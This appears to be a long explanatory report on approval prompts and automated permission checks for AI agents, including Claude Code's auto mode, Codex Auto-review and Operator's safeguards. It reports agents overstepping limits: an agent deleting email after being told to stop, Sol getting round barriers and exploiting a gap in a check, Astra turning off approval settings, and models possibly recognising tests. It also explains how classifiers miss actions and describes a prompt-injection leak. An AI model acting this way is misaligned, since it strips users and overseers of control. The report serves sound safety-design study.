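The threshold falls because asking has become less useful, but the action is as dangerous as before, so the lower threshold doesn't justify acting. At a confidence of 0.98, acting without asking loses €10 on average. Asking the reviewer who catches 5 percent of mistakes also loses €10, made up of €9.50 from the mistakes that get through and €0.50 for the question.

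The agent can also hold back, and a poor reviewer makes that the better choice far more often. Suppose the action is worth €10 to the user if it is right, and doing nothing is worth zero. Proposing the action then beats holding back only if

€10·*p* − (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)·€500 − €0.50 > 0.

Combining the two conditions gives:

| Share of mistakes the reviewer catches | Hold back | Ask | Act without asking |
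|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 60% | below 0.955 | 0.955 to 0.998 | above 0.998 |
| 13.6% | below 0.979 | 0.979 to 0.993 | above 0.993 |
| 5% | below 0.980 | never | above 0.980 |

If a reviewer catches 13.6 percent of mistakes, the agent shouldn't propose an action that it is 95 percent sure is right. It should first resolve its doubt or make a mistake less harmful, for example by preparing a draft. A clarifying question such as "This Friday or next?" helps because the reviewer can't answer it with an automatic yes.

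These numbers are too fine for current agents' confidence estimates, and some actions need the user's permission at any confidence.

The formula treats *h* as fixed, but each prompt may lower it for later prompts. Suppose an action has a 10 percent chance of being a €500 mistake, for an expected loss of €50. At the rates in Anthropic's trial, a prompt about it saves €8.50 early in a session and €2.50 after 50 other prompts. If those prompts caused the decline, each one reduced the saving from a later prompt by €0.12. With ten such actions still to come, each needless prompt would add €1.20 in lost protection to the €0.50 cost of asking.

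### What helps people review

Changing a message's appearance is one of the few measures that researchers have tested over several weeks, and it slowed habituation but did not stop it. *The Fog of Warnings* suggests the simpler rule, for agents, of giving dangerous actions a prompt that looks different from the routine ones. None of these studies tested either measure on an agent's approval prompts.

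Steering people towards the safe option can have a larger effect. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014) tested six designs on 130,754 warnings. Chrome users heeded 44 percent of warnings when they saw a version of Firefox's design, up from about 30 percent. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested a new design with a bright button for leaving the site and a link for continuing that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". Users heeded 58 percent of these warnings, compared with 31 percent of those with the old design. When Google released the new design to everyone, the share of warnings heeded rose from 37 to 62 percent and was still 61 percent months later.

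Plain wording had much less effect. Putting the new text in the old design raised the share of warnings that users heeded by only 1.2 percentage points. In a separate survey, 49 percent of people who saw the new text correctly picked the threat from two options, up from 38 percent but no better than guessing. Many users evidently left the site without understanding why. That is acceptable for a browser warning, because leaving is nearly always safe. An agent's prompt that pushed everyone towards "no" would stop much useful work, so such prompts suit only rare and dangerous actions.

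The evidence on extra clicks is mixed. Of the Firefox users who made the first two of the three clicks needed to bypass an SSL warning, 84 percent also made the third. Akhawe and Felt concluded that designers should not rely on extra clicks. Felt and colleagues put the benefit of extra steps at 2 to 15 percent, depending on how complicated each step is.

Asking less often should help, because attention fades with repetition and recovers with rest, but the effect depends on how a designer removes the prompts. Yan let some participants set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than participants who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They had personally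 approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why these participants approved more.

Showing users the exact effect of an action is common advice, but it has had little direct testing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. A prompt that said "Delete 412 files from Tax Records, with no backup" would give the user something to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action. It notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so a user who rejects one command may soon be asked to approve another with the same effect.

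Wu and colleagues' survey offers the best support for previews. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review. Developers who reviewed code carefully in general showed no such difference, so it is less likely that the diff readers were simply more careful. But this was one of only a few links the researchers found among the 76 they tested, and in another, developers who consulted documentation were more likely to approve access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review.

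Asking for approval of a plan replaces many small decisions with one that users appear to take more seriously. The high rejection rate for plans fits that view, although no trial has tested whether users catch a planted error more often in a plan than in a permission prompt. Despite the trial, Anthropic advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Someone checking one important change is better placed to notice an error than someone answering the fiftieth prompt of the session.

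## Automated checks in place of approval prompts

People who approve dozens of routine actions tend to miss a dangerous one, so several companies now use software for most of the reviewing. A second model checks each risky action and allows or blocks it. The user usually sees a prompt only if the agent can't find an acceptable way to continue. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced such checks for their coding agents in spring 2026. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, is now the default in Claude Code on every plan.

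### How auto mode decides

An action passes through up to three stages, as Anthropic's documentation explains, and the first that applies settles it:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules in which the user or their employer has listed actions to allow, forbid or always ask about. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one for any Python script, because they would let dangerous commands skip the check.
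2. It allows most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else, such as shell commands and network requests, to a model called the classifier.

The classifier first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

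Auto mode checks for actions that irreversibly destroy something, send private data outside, weaken security or affect other people's work. It then checks whether the user authorised the specific action. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode should block both actions.

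To clear such a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, a user who allows a force-push (which overwrites a branch's shared history) must also name the branch. One approval normally covers one action. A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, but the classifier can fail to apply it after Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

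The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination without authority to share them there. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

When a check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, manual approval resumes. If no user is present, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

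### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. A separate filter scans incoming material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

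Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the classifier worse at judging actions that went beyond the request. Without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The restriction deprives the classifier of some information it needs. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Claude Code now supplies some of the missing information itself. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

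### Errors in both directions

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how often the classifier made each kind of mistake, with and without the second look:

| Test | Quick decision only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from staff sessions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

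The 17 percent miss rate is the most relevant because it comes from actions taken in real work. But it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

The second look prevents many needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the second look prevents about 780 needless blocks for each extra dangerous action it allows. At 30 seconds per needless block, that saves six and a half hours. On time alone, the trade is worthwhile if the average dangerous action sets work back by less than that, which may be true of a deleted branch that someone can restore but not of a lost customer database. Without the second look, though, needless blocks alone would bring back manual approval after about 235 reviewed actions.

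In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to force-push, or approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but deliberately left unclear how much the agent could change and how much risk it could take. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far, partly because 37 percent of all changes were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. When an agent lacked the usual command for a task, it often got the same effect by editing a file.

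The classifier also did badly on the actions it did review. It blocked about 30 percent of those that went too far and 32 percent of those that did not, so its decisions were no better than chance. Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because the requests were so different. But vague requests are common, and a check on what the user authorised is most useful when the request doesn't make that clear. The test dates from April 2026, so it doesn't cover later improvements.

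### The evidence from August

In May and June 2026, the rate of serious unrequested harm in flagged sessions was 6.3 percent with manual approval and 2.4 percent in auto mode. Anthropic published these figures that August, when it made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. Harm counted as serious if a model scored it 7 or more out of 10, which meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's database.

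These percentages depend on what the safety systems flag, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose both groups had the same number of sessions, with ten harmful sessions in each. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, many of the latter for harmless reasons, the harmful shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though both groups had done equal harm. The data also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use it.

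Auto mode was also optional in those months, and Anthropic had advised people to keep reviewing changes to high-stakes systems themselves. Users who followed that advice would have put their most dangerous work in the manual group, which could explain some or all of the gap. Selection could also have worked in the opposite direction, if auto mode attracted people who would otherwise have switched off every check. The gap appeared at every level of harm, but either kind of selection could produce that pattern.

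Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved it, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. That figure includes attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic, so the results on attacks it had withheld are better evidence of general improvement. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so 7 percent is not an estimate of how much auto mode misses in everyday use.

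Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could hijack the agent. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. But with all checks off, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent, so the models resisted nearly every attack without help. The test is more informative about OpenAI's check, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19 to 6 percent.

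Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. It needs approval for actions outside those limits. With Auto-review on, a second agent answers most of these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a design that differs from Anthropic's in several ways:

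| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most actions except reading and editing project files | Requests to leave the sandbox, and some uses of outside tools |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible updates and the results of its actions |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
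| What happens at the limit | The user approves actions manually | Codex stops work on the current request |

Codex's reviewer can look things up, so it could find out where the name "job abc123" came from. But it also reads material that an attacker may have written, which Anthropic's classifier avoids reading. Neither reviewer sees the agent's private reasoning.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Under manual approval, users would have been prompted about the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three.

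Trębacz and colleagues also ran Auto-review on requests that users had already approved, and it accepted 99.1 percent. The 0.9 percent it rejected may not all be errors, since users sometimes approve things they should refuse. On synthetic cases in which the agent went too far, Auto-review caught 90.3 percent. Auto mode missed 17 percent of real cases, but synthetic cases can be easier to recognise, so these figures don't show that Auto-review is better.

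Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, which keeps the number of reviews small but misses any harmful actions inside the sandbox. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of check ever to provide a guarantee.

### A threshold without numbers

Both checks require stronger evidence that the user wants an action when the action is more damaging, though neither calculates a probability or puts a number on the damage. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sets this out as grades of risk. Auto-review can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions if no rule forbids them. High-risk actions also need "enough user authorization". Auto-review refuses critical-risk actions whatever the user has said.

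In Horvitz's terms, the grade of risk stands for the loss from a wrong action, and the evidence of authorisation for the probability that the user wants the action. The top grade works like a threshold that no evidence can reach, so no benefit can justify the action.

Anthropic's rules have a similar structure. Some blocks are absolute, but others don't apply if the user or their employer has written an exception, or if a message describes the exact action.

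The wording leaves the threshold vague, since "enough" authorisation could mean 95 or 99.9 percent certainty, and two versions of the model might apply it differently. A designer can estimate a check's trade-off only by measuring its errors, as in the calculation about needless blocks. Anthropic's account of the classifier's misses suggests that it judges an action's danger better than it judges whether the user agreed to the action.

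*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a check in Amazon's coding tool that approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when it isn't sure. This is closer to Horvitz's three-option rule than auto mode, where the agent usually has to try something else before asking the user.

An automated check can detect that authorisation is missing but can't supply it. A check on the Lisbon ticket purchase could detect that the woman had said only "Friday" and that the agent had entered 12 June, but someone would still have to ask her. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions. That is reasonable for code that the user can review and change later, but risky for a nonrefundable purchase.

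### Whether the user should still decide

Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, describes how making auto mode the default affects responsibility. He had switched it on himself and knew what it did, so if something went wrong, "that was on me". The default also applies to people who never thought about it. A user who approves each action has at least had the chance to understand it and accept the consequences. If software approves the actions, the user may know little about what the agent did, and it is less clear who should answer for any damage.

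The usual reply is that inattentive approval already gave users little understanding or real responsibility. Someone who accepts a command without reading it understands it no better than someone who never saw it. Blaming the user for the result mainly protects the company that designed the prompt. Kiro users approved 97.1 percent of requests in one week, almost the same share as Claude Code users. Giri and Raina argue that prompts add value only "when the decision is real".

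This reply is convincing for people who approve actions by habit, and even more so for those who had turned off all checks. It doesn't apply to people who carefully review and manually approve every action, for whom Anthropic in March called auto mode "arguably a regression." By Anthropic's figures from that month, a person would have to catch more than 83 percent of the actions that went too far to do better than the classifier, which few people are likely to manage over a long session.

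The reply also doesn't restore users' understanding of what the agent did. Logs can help with this afterwards. OpenAI (2026) logs the requests, approvals and results from its own use of Codex, and its security team consults these logs when something looks suspicious. Logs make it easier to find out who or what caused damage, but they don't prevent it.

The company that writes the check and makes it the default should take on at least part of the responsibility. Yet Anthropic warns users that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Such a warning is little help to people who don't know they are relying on the check.

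Anthropic's settings let users require a prompt for chosen commands, such as every push to a shared project, and leave the rest to the classifier. These rules match a command as written, so an agent can unintentionally bypass one by writing the same push differently. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage when a human or automated reviewer makes a mistake.

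## Confirmation rules in assistants that browse, send and delete

A general-purpose assistant that books tables and answers email often faces questions that only the user can answer, such as which of two colleagues called Anna should get a message. Companies that make such assistants therefore still have them ask the user, and publish rules for when they must ask.

AI developers' most general documents state only a principle. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of a question. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, focuses more on timing. It says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time in a long task, and asks Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making a choice that is easy to reverse or posing the question while it continues. It says a pause is most likely to be worth the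 delay just before a destructive action. The two documents are compatible, and both leave the threshold to the model's judgement. The rules for particular products are more specific.

### Operator's four safeguards

Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, used a web browser by looking at screenshots and controlling a cursor and keyboard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company graded tasks and actions by how much harm they could do to the user or others and how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. Together with OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, it sets out four safeguards:

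| Safeguard | Where it applied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Purchases, emails, deleted calendar events | Operator prepared the action and asked before finishing it |
| Takeover | Passwords and payment details | The user typed them, and Operator took no screenshots |
| Watch mode | Sensitive sites, such as email | Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page |
| Refusal | Bank transactions, share trading, decisions on job applications | Operator declined the task |

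The safeguards become stricter as the possible damage grows, but they do not depend on the assistant's confidence. Operator had to ask before every purchase, however sure it was of what the user wanted. Horvitz's rule would have let it skip the question when it was confident enough. Fixed rules do not require a precise confidence estimate, but they make the assistant ask some questions whose answers are obvious.

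Operator received its confirmation rule as written instructions. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, obtained a copy, and Willison (2025) remarked on how often the instructions told Operator to ask. The fuller text in *OpenAI Operator System Prompt* required Operator to get approval before "the final step of any task with external side effects", including deleting, editing data, making appointments and moving files. Operator was not to ask about intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a shopping cart.

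An assistant that asks only at the last step interrupts the user less, but it can do harm before it asks. In an attack that Willison describes, Rehberger got Operator to open a website where the user was logged in, copy the user's private email address and type it into a text box on another page. That page sent the text as Operator typed it, so the address leaked before there was any form to submit.

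OpenAI also measured how often Operator made mistakes without these safeguards. In 100 typical tasks, such as shopping and managing email, it made 13 errors. The user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe. Operator emailed the wrong person, twice wrongly removed labels from many emails at once, set a medication reminder with the wrong date, and ordered the wrong food item.

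According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases where it should have, so the estimate seems to assume that users notice nearly every mistake they see. In Yan's study, people who reviewed each action blocked about 60 percent of the actions that went beyond their request. At that rate, Operator's confirmations would have stopped about 55 percent of mistakes. A person can approve a medication reminder, for example, without checking its date.

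### How often assistants ask when they should

In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported separate scores for the most serious actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced a revised test, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used again. Each figure below is the share of cases in which the assistant asked when it should have:

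| Published | Assistant or model | General score | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | 92% | not given | not given |
| July 2025 | Operator with GPT-4o | 90.8% | not given | not given |
| July 2025 | Operator with o3 | 92.1% | not given | not given |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| March 2026 (new test) | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
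| March 2026 (new test) | GPT-5.3-Codex | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| March 2026 (new test) | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| April 2026 (new test) | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The assistants asked most reliably where a mistake would be most serious, as the principle requires. ChatGPT agent also asked every time before changing who could open a document. The general score rose only from 91 to 94 percent, which may not be a real improvement because the test changed. OpenAI says ChatGPT agent's score of 91.0 percent is too low because the test counted many correct confirmations as failures.

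An assistant that scores 94 percent can still act without approval, and this is more likely to affect people who use it often. If an assistant takes ten actions a week that need approval, and each has an independent 6 percent chance of going ahead without it, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one does in a given week.

These scores also do not measure needless questions, so an assistant that asked before every click would score 100 percent. OpenAI does track unnecessary requests for confirmation, but in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where it groups them with deceptive behaviours such as false claims about completed work. Designers of browsing assistants need the same measurement for purchases, messages and deletions, alongside the share of risky actions the assistant confirms, to tell whether a model with a higher score has better judgement or just asks more.

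Refusals were less reliable than confirmations for some tasks. ChatGPT agent refused 89 percent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, while Operator refused 92 percent with GPT-4o and 98 percent with o3. ChatGPT agent might still have asked for confirmation before some of the transfers it failed to refuse, because it always did so in the test of financial transactions.

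An assistant that asks doesn't always wait for the answer. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, notes that the assistant could sometimes continue if the user didn't respond to a request for feedback. That would be sensible when choosing between two search terms, but not between two recipients.

### What users can switch off

ChatGPT agent is no longer available. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks and to a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI had already changed how it trained its models to handle confirmation. Until GPT-5.4, it trained a single confirmation policy into them. From March 2026, it trained them to follow whatever policy their instructions contained, so that it could correct a rule without training a new model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, developers could write their own policies to suit the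 risk they were willing to take. Users could not do so at first.

Users now have several settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels for connected apps, such as an email account:

| Setting | Reading information | Low-risk changes | Higher-risk changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Acts | Asks | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Acts if the risk is low | Acts | Asks or refuses |
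| Allow all actions | Acts | Acts | Acts, within fixed safety limits |

An action may count as higher-risk if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending a message, deleting a file, changing who has access to something and spending money. The account-wide default does not offer "Allow all actions", but a user may be able to choose it for a single app. Someone could therefore let the assistant reorganise a calendar freely and still approve every email before it is sent.

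An approval prompt can also offer "Allow low-risk actions" or "Always allow". These options are convenient, but they appear when the user wants to get on with a task and may not be thinking about what the assistant will do later. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" on accounts managed by an employer or for actions that need an extra safety review.

ChatGPT's cloud browser has a separate permission for visiting websites. It asks by default before using a site, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve sites itself after checking their relevance and risk, or allow all sites, which OpenAI discourages. Consequential actions need their own confirmation under every setting. The browser sometimes asked the MacStories reviewer to take control when the screen had frozen, and handing over a task is only a useful safeguard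 if the user can then complete it.

Some confirmations can't be given in advance. When ChatGPT uses tools that a website provides, it must explain what sensitive information it is about to share, with whom and why. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says ChatGPT asks immediately before sending the information, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. Text on the website doesn't count as the user's approval.

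Other companies draw similar lines:

- **Google** said in December 2025 that the agent in its Chrome browser would ask before opening banking or medical sites, before signing in with a saved password, and before purchases, payments and messages.
- **Anthropic** advises people who use Claude in the Chrome browser to review its proposed actions, especially on unfamiliar sites. Anthropic also strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts, and suggests a separate browser profile with no access to banking or healthcare. This leaves the user to enforce a limit that Operator tried to enforce by refusing.
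- **Microsoft's** Magentic-UI requires approval for file uploads, and **Amazon's** guidelines for Alexa apps require it for orders.
- **Mistral**, a French AI company, lets users decide for each function of a connected app whether its assistant must ask. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* warns that the stop button may not work once an action is running, and that an action that has reached an outside system should be considered done.

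In companies, the person who builds an agent may decide for everyone who uses it whether it asks before acting. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that change something require human approval by default, but that an agent's builder can alter this. The people harmed by a mistake may therefore have had no say in whether the agent asked first.

### What a written policy adds

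OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) offers the best evidence on whether a confirmation policy prevents harm, because it tested the same models with and without one. The models worked in simulated email, messaging, sales and project software. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately treacherous, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often two of the models caused each kind of harm:

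| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half, and two smaller models from the same generation improved by similar amounts. Astra's rate, however, fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent, as OpenAI had already trained it to be more careful with consequential actions. That drop could be chance, since OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks.

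The policy worked best on transactions, where it cut Sol's rate by about 80 percent. A purchase has an obvious last step that a rule can name. Data leaks fell by only 38 percent for Sol and not at all for Astra. An assistant can leak data while filling in an ordinary form or attaching the wrong file, and it can't follow a rule about sharing private data unless it recognises that it is sharing some.

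These results don't show how much the policy would help real users. The test measured harm but not needless questions, so the policy may have worked partly by making the models ask about everything.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra did only two to three times better than Sol in these workplace tests. The gap was far larger in tests that resembled a recent security incident, where Astra's rate of misbehaviour fell to zero. The two- to threefold figure is right for the version with the policy, which users get by default. Without the policy, Astra did more than five times better than Sol. Much of Astra's advantage therefore comes from its training, which the policy partly makes up for in Sol, the older model.

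The essay also raises the possibility that Astra behaved well because it recognised the tests. In Apollo Research's own tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples, and in more when it reasoned for longer. However, when OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, and the gap was just as large in the tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested. This is only partial reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

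In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7 percent less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 89 percent less often than Sol. By those figures, Fable 5.1 had fewer than half as many unintended outcomes as Sol. OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, designed the test.

### Agents that never stop working

In late September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents based on Astra that run continuously on their own cloud computers and contact the user through ChatGPT, text message, email or Slack. A sleeping user can't answer a confirmation request, and an agent that works for weeks has more chances to act on permission that no longer applies.

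OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and gave it higher priority than in Codex. Testers who tried to manipulate early versions found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and sought approval. After OpenAI revised the policy, these problems no longer appeared in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask permission. In effect, the policy overrides that instruction, which is defensible when the agent would disclose someone's private data but may irritate the user when the stakes are low.

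OpenAI also changed the agent's permissions in the middle of tasks. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change was explicit. (Seventeen successes are still compatible with a failure rate of one in seven.)

Unstated changes were harder. In another test, dots worked through a series of related tasks and had to infer from business records and context what each one allowed. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6 percent of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe, but the result suggests that an agent can apply permission given for one job to the next, and the user is unlikely to notice because the agent does not detect a need to ask.

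### When the agent goes ahead anyway

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to go through her email and suggest what to delete, and told it to wait for her approval before doing anything. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model operate a person's accounts and computer. The agent began deleting her email without approval and continued after she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop. It stopped only when she ran to the computer and ended the program.

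Yue blamed the size of her inbox. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. With the real one, the conversation grew so long that the software replaced the earlier part with a summary, which left out her instruction to wait. The agent didn't ask because it no longer had that instruction, not because it had weighed the risk of deleting email.

An agent can also ask for permission and then act without a real answer. The Echo did this by mistake when it took background talk for "right". The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be open by accident. Astra tried to get permission for certain actions in 81 percent of cases. In 27 percent, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and sometimes its reasoning identified them as automated.

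Agents also exceed the authority they have been given. Researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon reported in October 2026 that this happened in 19.2 percent of runs. Such rates depend heavily on the model and the tasks. In OpenAI's workplace tests, the overall rate of harm ranged from 3.0 to 19.7 percent depending on the model and whether it had a confirmation policy.

### Instructed and enforced confirmation

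Yue's rule existed only as text in the conversation, so it worked only if the model retained it, recognised that it applied and obeyed it. Operator's instructions and GPT-5.4's confirmation policy work the same way, although a company can make them more durable than a user's message by including them in every request and training the model to prioritise them.

Alternatively, the software around the model can enforce the rule. When the model requests a deletion, the program that carries out its requests waits until the user presses a button. If Yue's agent had worked like this, it would have deleted nothing without her approval, even if it had lost her instruction. She would have seen a prompt for the first email and, if the prompt appeared on her phone, could have refused the deletion there.

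Watch mode is a simple example of a fixed rule, since software can detect, without using the model, that the user has left the page. Mistral's settings for individual functions are another. Claude Code and Codex combine fixed rules with a model's judgement.

Enforcement works best when software can identify the action. A connected email app has a function for sending a message, so software can stop every use of it. In a browser, sending the same message is just a click, which the software may not be able to distinguish from a harmless one. Browsing assistants therefore depend more on written instructions, or on a second model that interprets each click. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* recommends using a connected app when it can do the task, and easier enforcement is one reason to follow that advice. But an approval rule for the email app offers no protection if the assistant can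 open the same mailbox in its browser.

| | Instructed rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | In the text the model reads | In the program that carries out actions |
| What it can cover | Anything a person can describe, such as "ask before you share anything private" | Actions the program can recognise, such as a call to "send" |
| How it fails | The model forgets, misreads or overrides it | The agent finds a route it doesn't cover, or changes the setting |
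| What a failure looks like | The agent acts and no prompt appears | The same, or a prompt that the user approves without reading |

In OpenAI's tests, Sol tried to get round barriers in workplace tasks, such as a message denying it access, in 64 percent of runs, compared with 19 percent for Astra. Most of those situations were low-stakes. When Codex's Auto-review had explicitly refused a request, Sol tried to get round the refusal in only 5 percent of runs and Astra never did. Most of Sol's attempts repeated a similar command, but in 0.3 percent of runs it exploited a gap in how the check had been set up. A clear refusal with an explanation seems to stop models more often than a bare error message, although the two tests used different tasks.

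An agent with enough access can also remove the enforcement of confirmation rules. In the replayed coding tasks, someone asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes once they met certain conditions. Without being asked to, Astra gave the helper every available action in the company's chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions. It then scheduled the helper to run. OpenAI counted this among the serious cases, which made up 0.063 percent of the total. The helper would then have worked without any prompts, so the last useful time to ask was before Astra changed the approval setting. An enforced rule has to cover changes to that setting too, and the agent must not be able to approve them.

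## Payments: checks that grow with the amount

AI companies seldom specify in their confirmation rules how sure an assistant must be before it acts. European payment law sets numerical thresholds for a similar decision. A bank or other payment provider normally has to verify who is paying before it accepts an online payment. It may skip this check when the risk is low, but to skip it for larger payments, it must first show a lower fraud rate.

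The check, called strong customer authentication, requires at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint, or a fingerprint and a code on the customer's phone. The rules appear in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) and have applied since September 2019.

### Fraud rates and amounts

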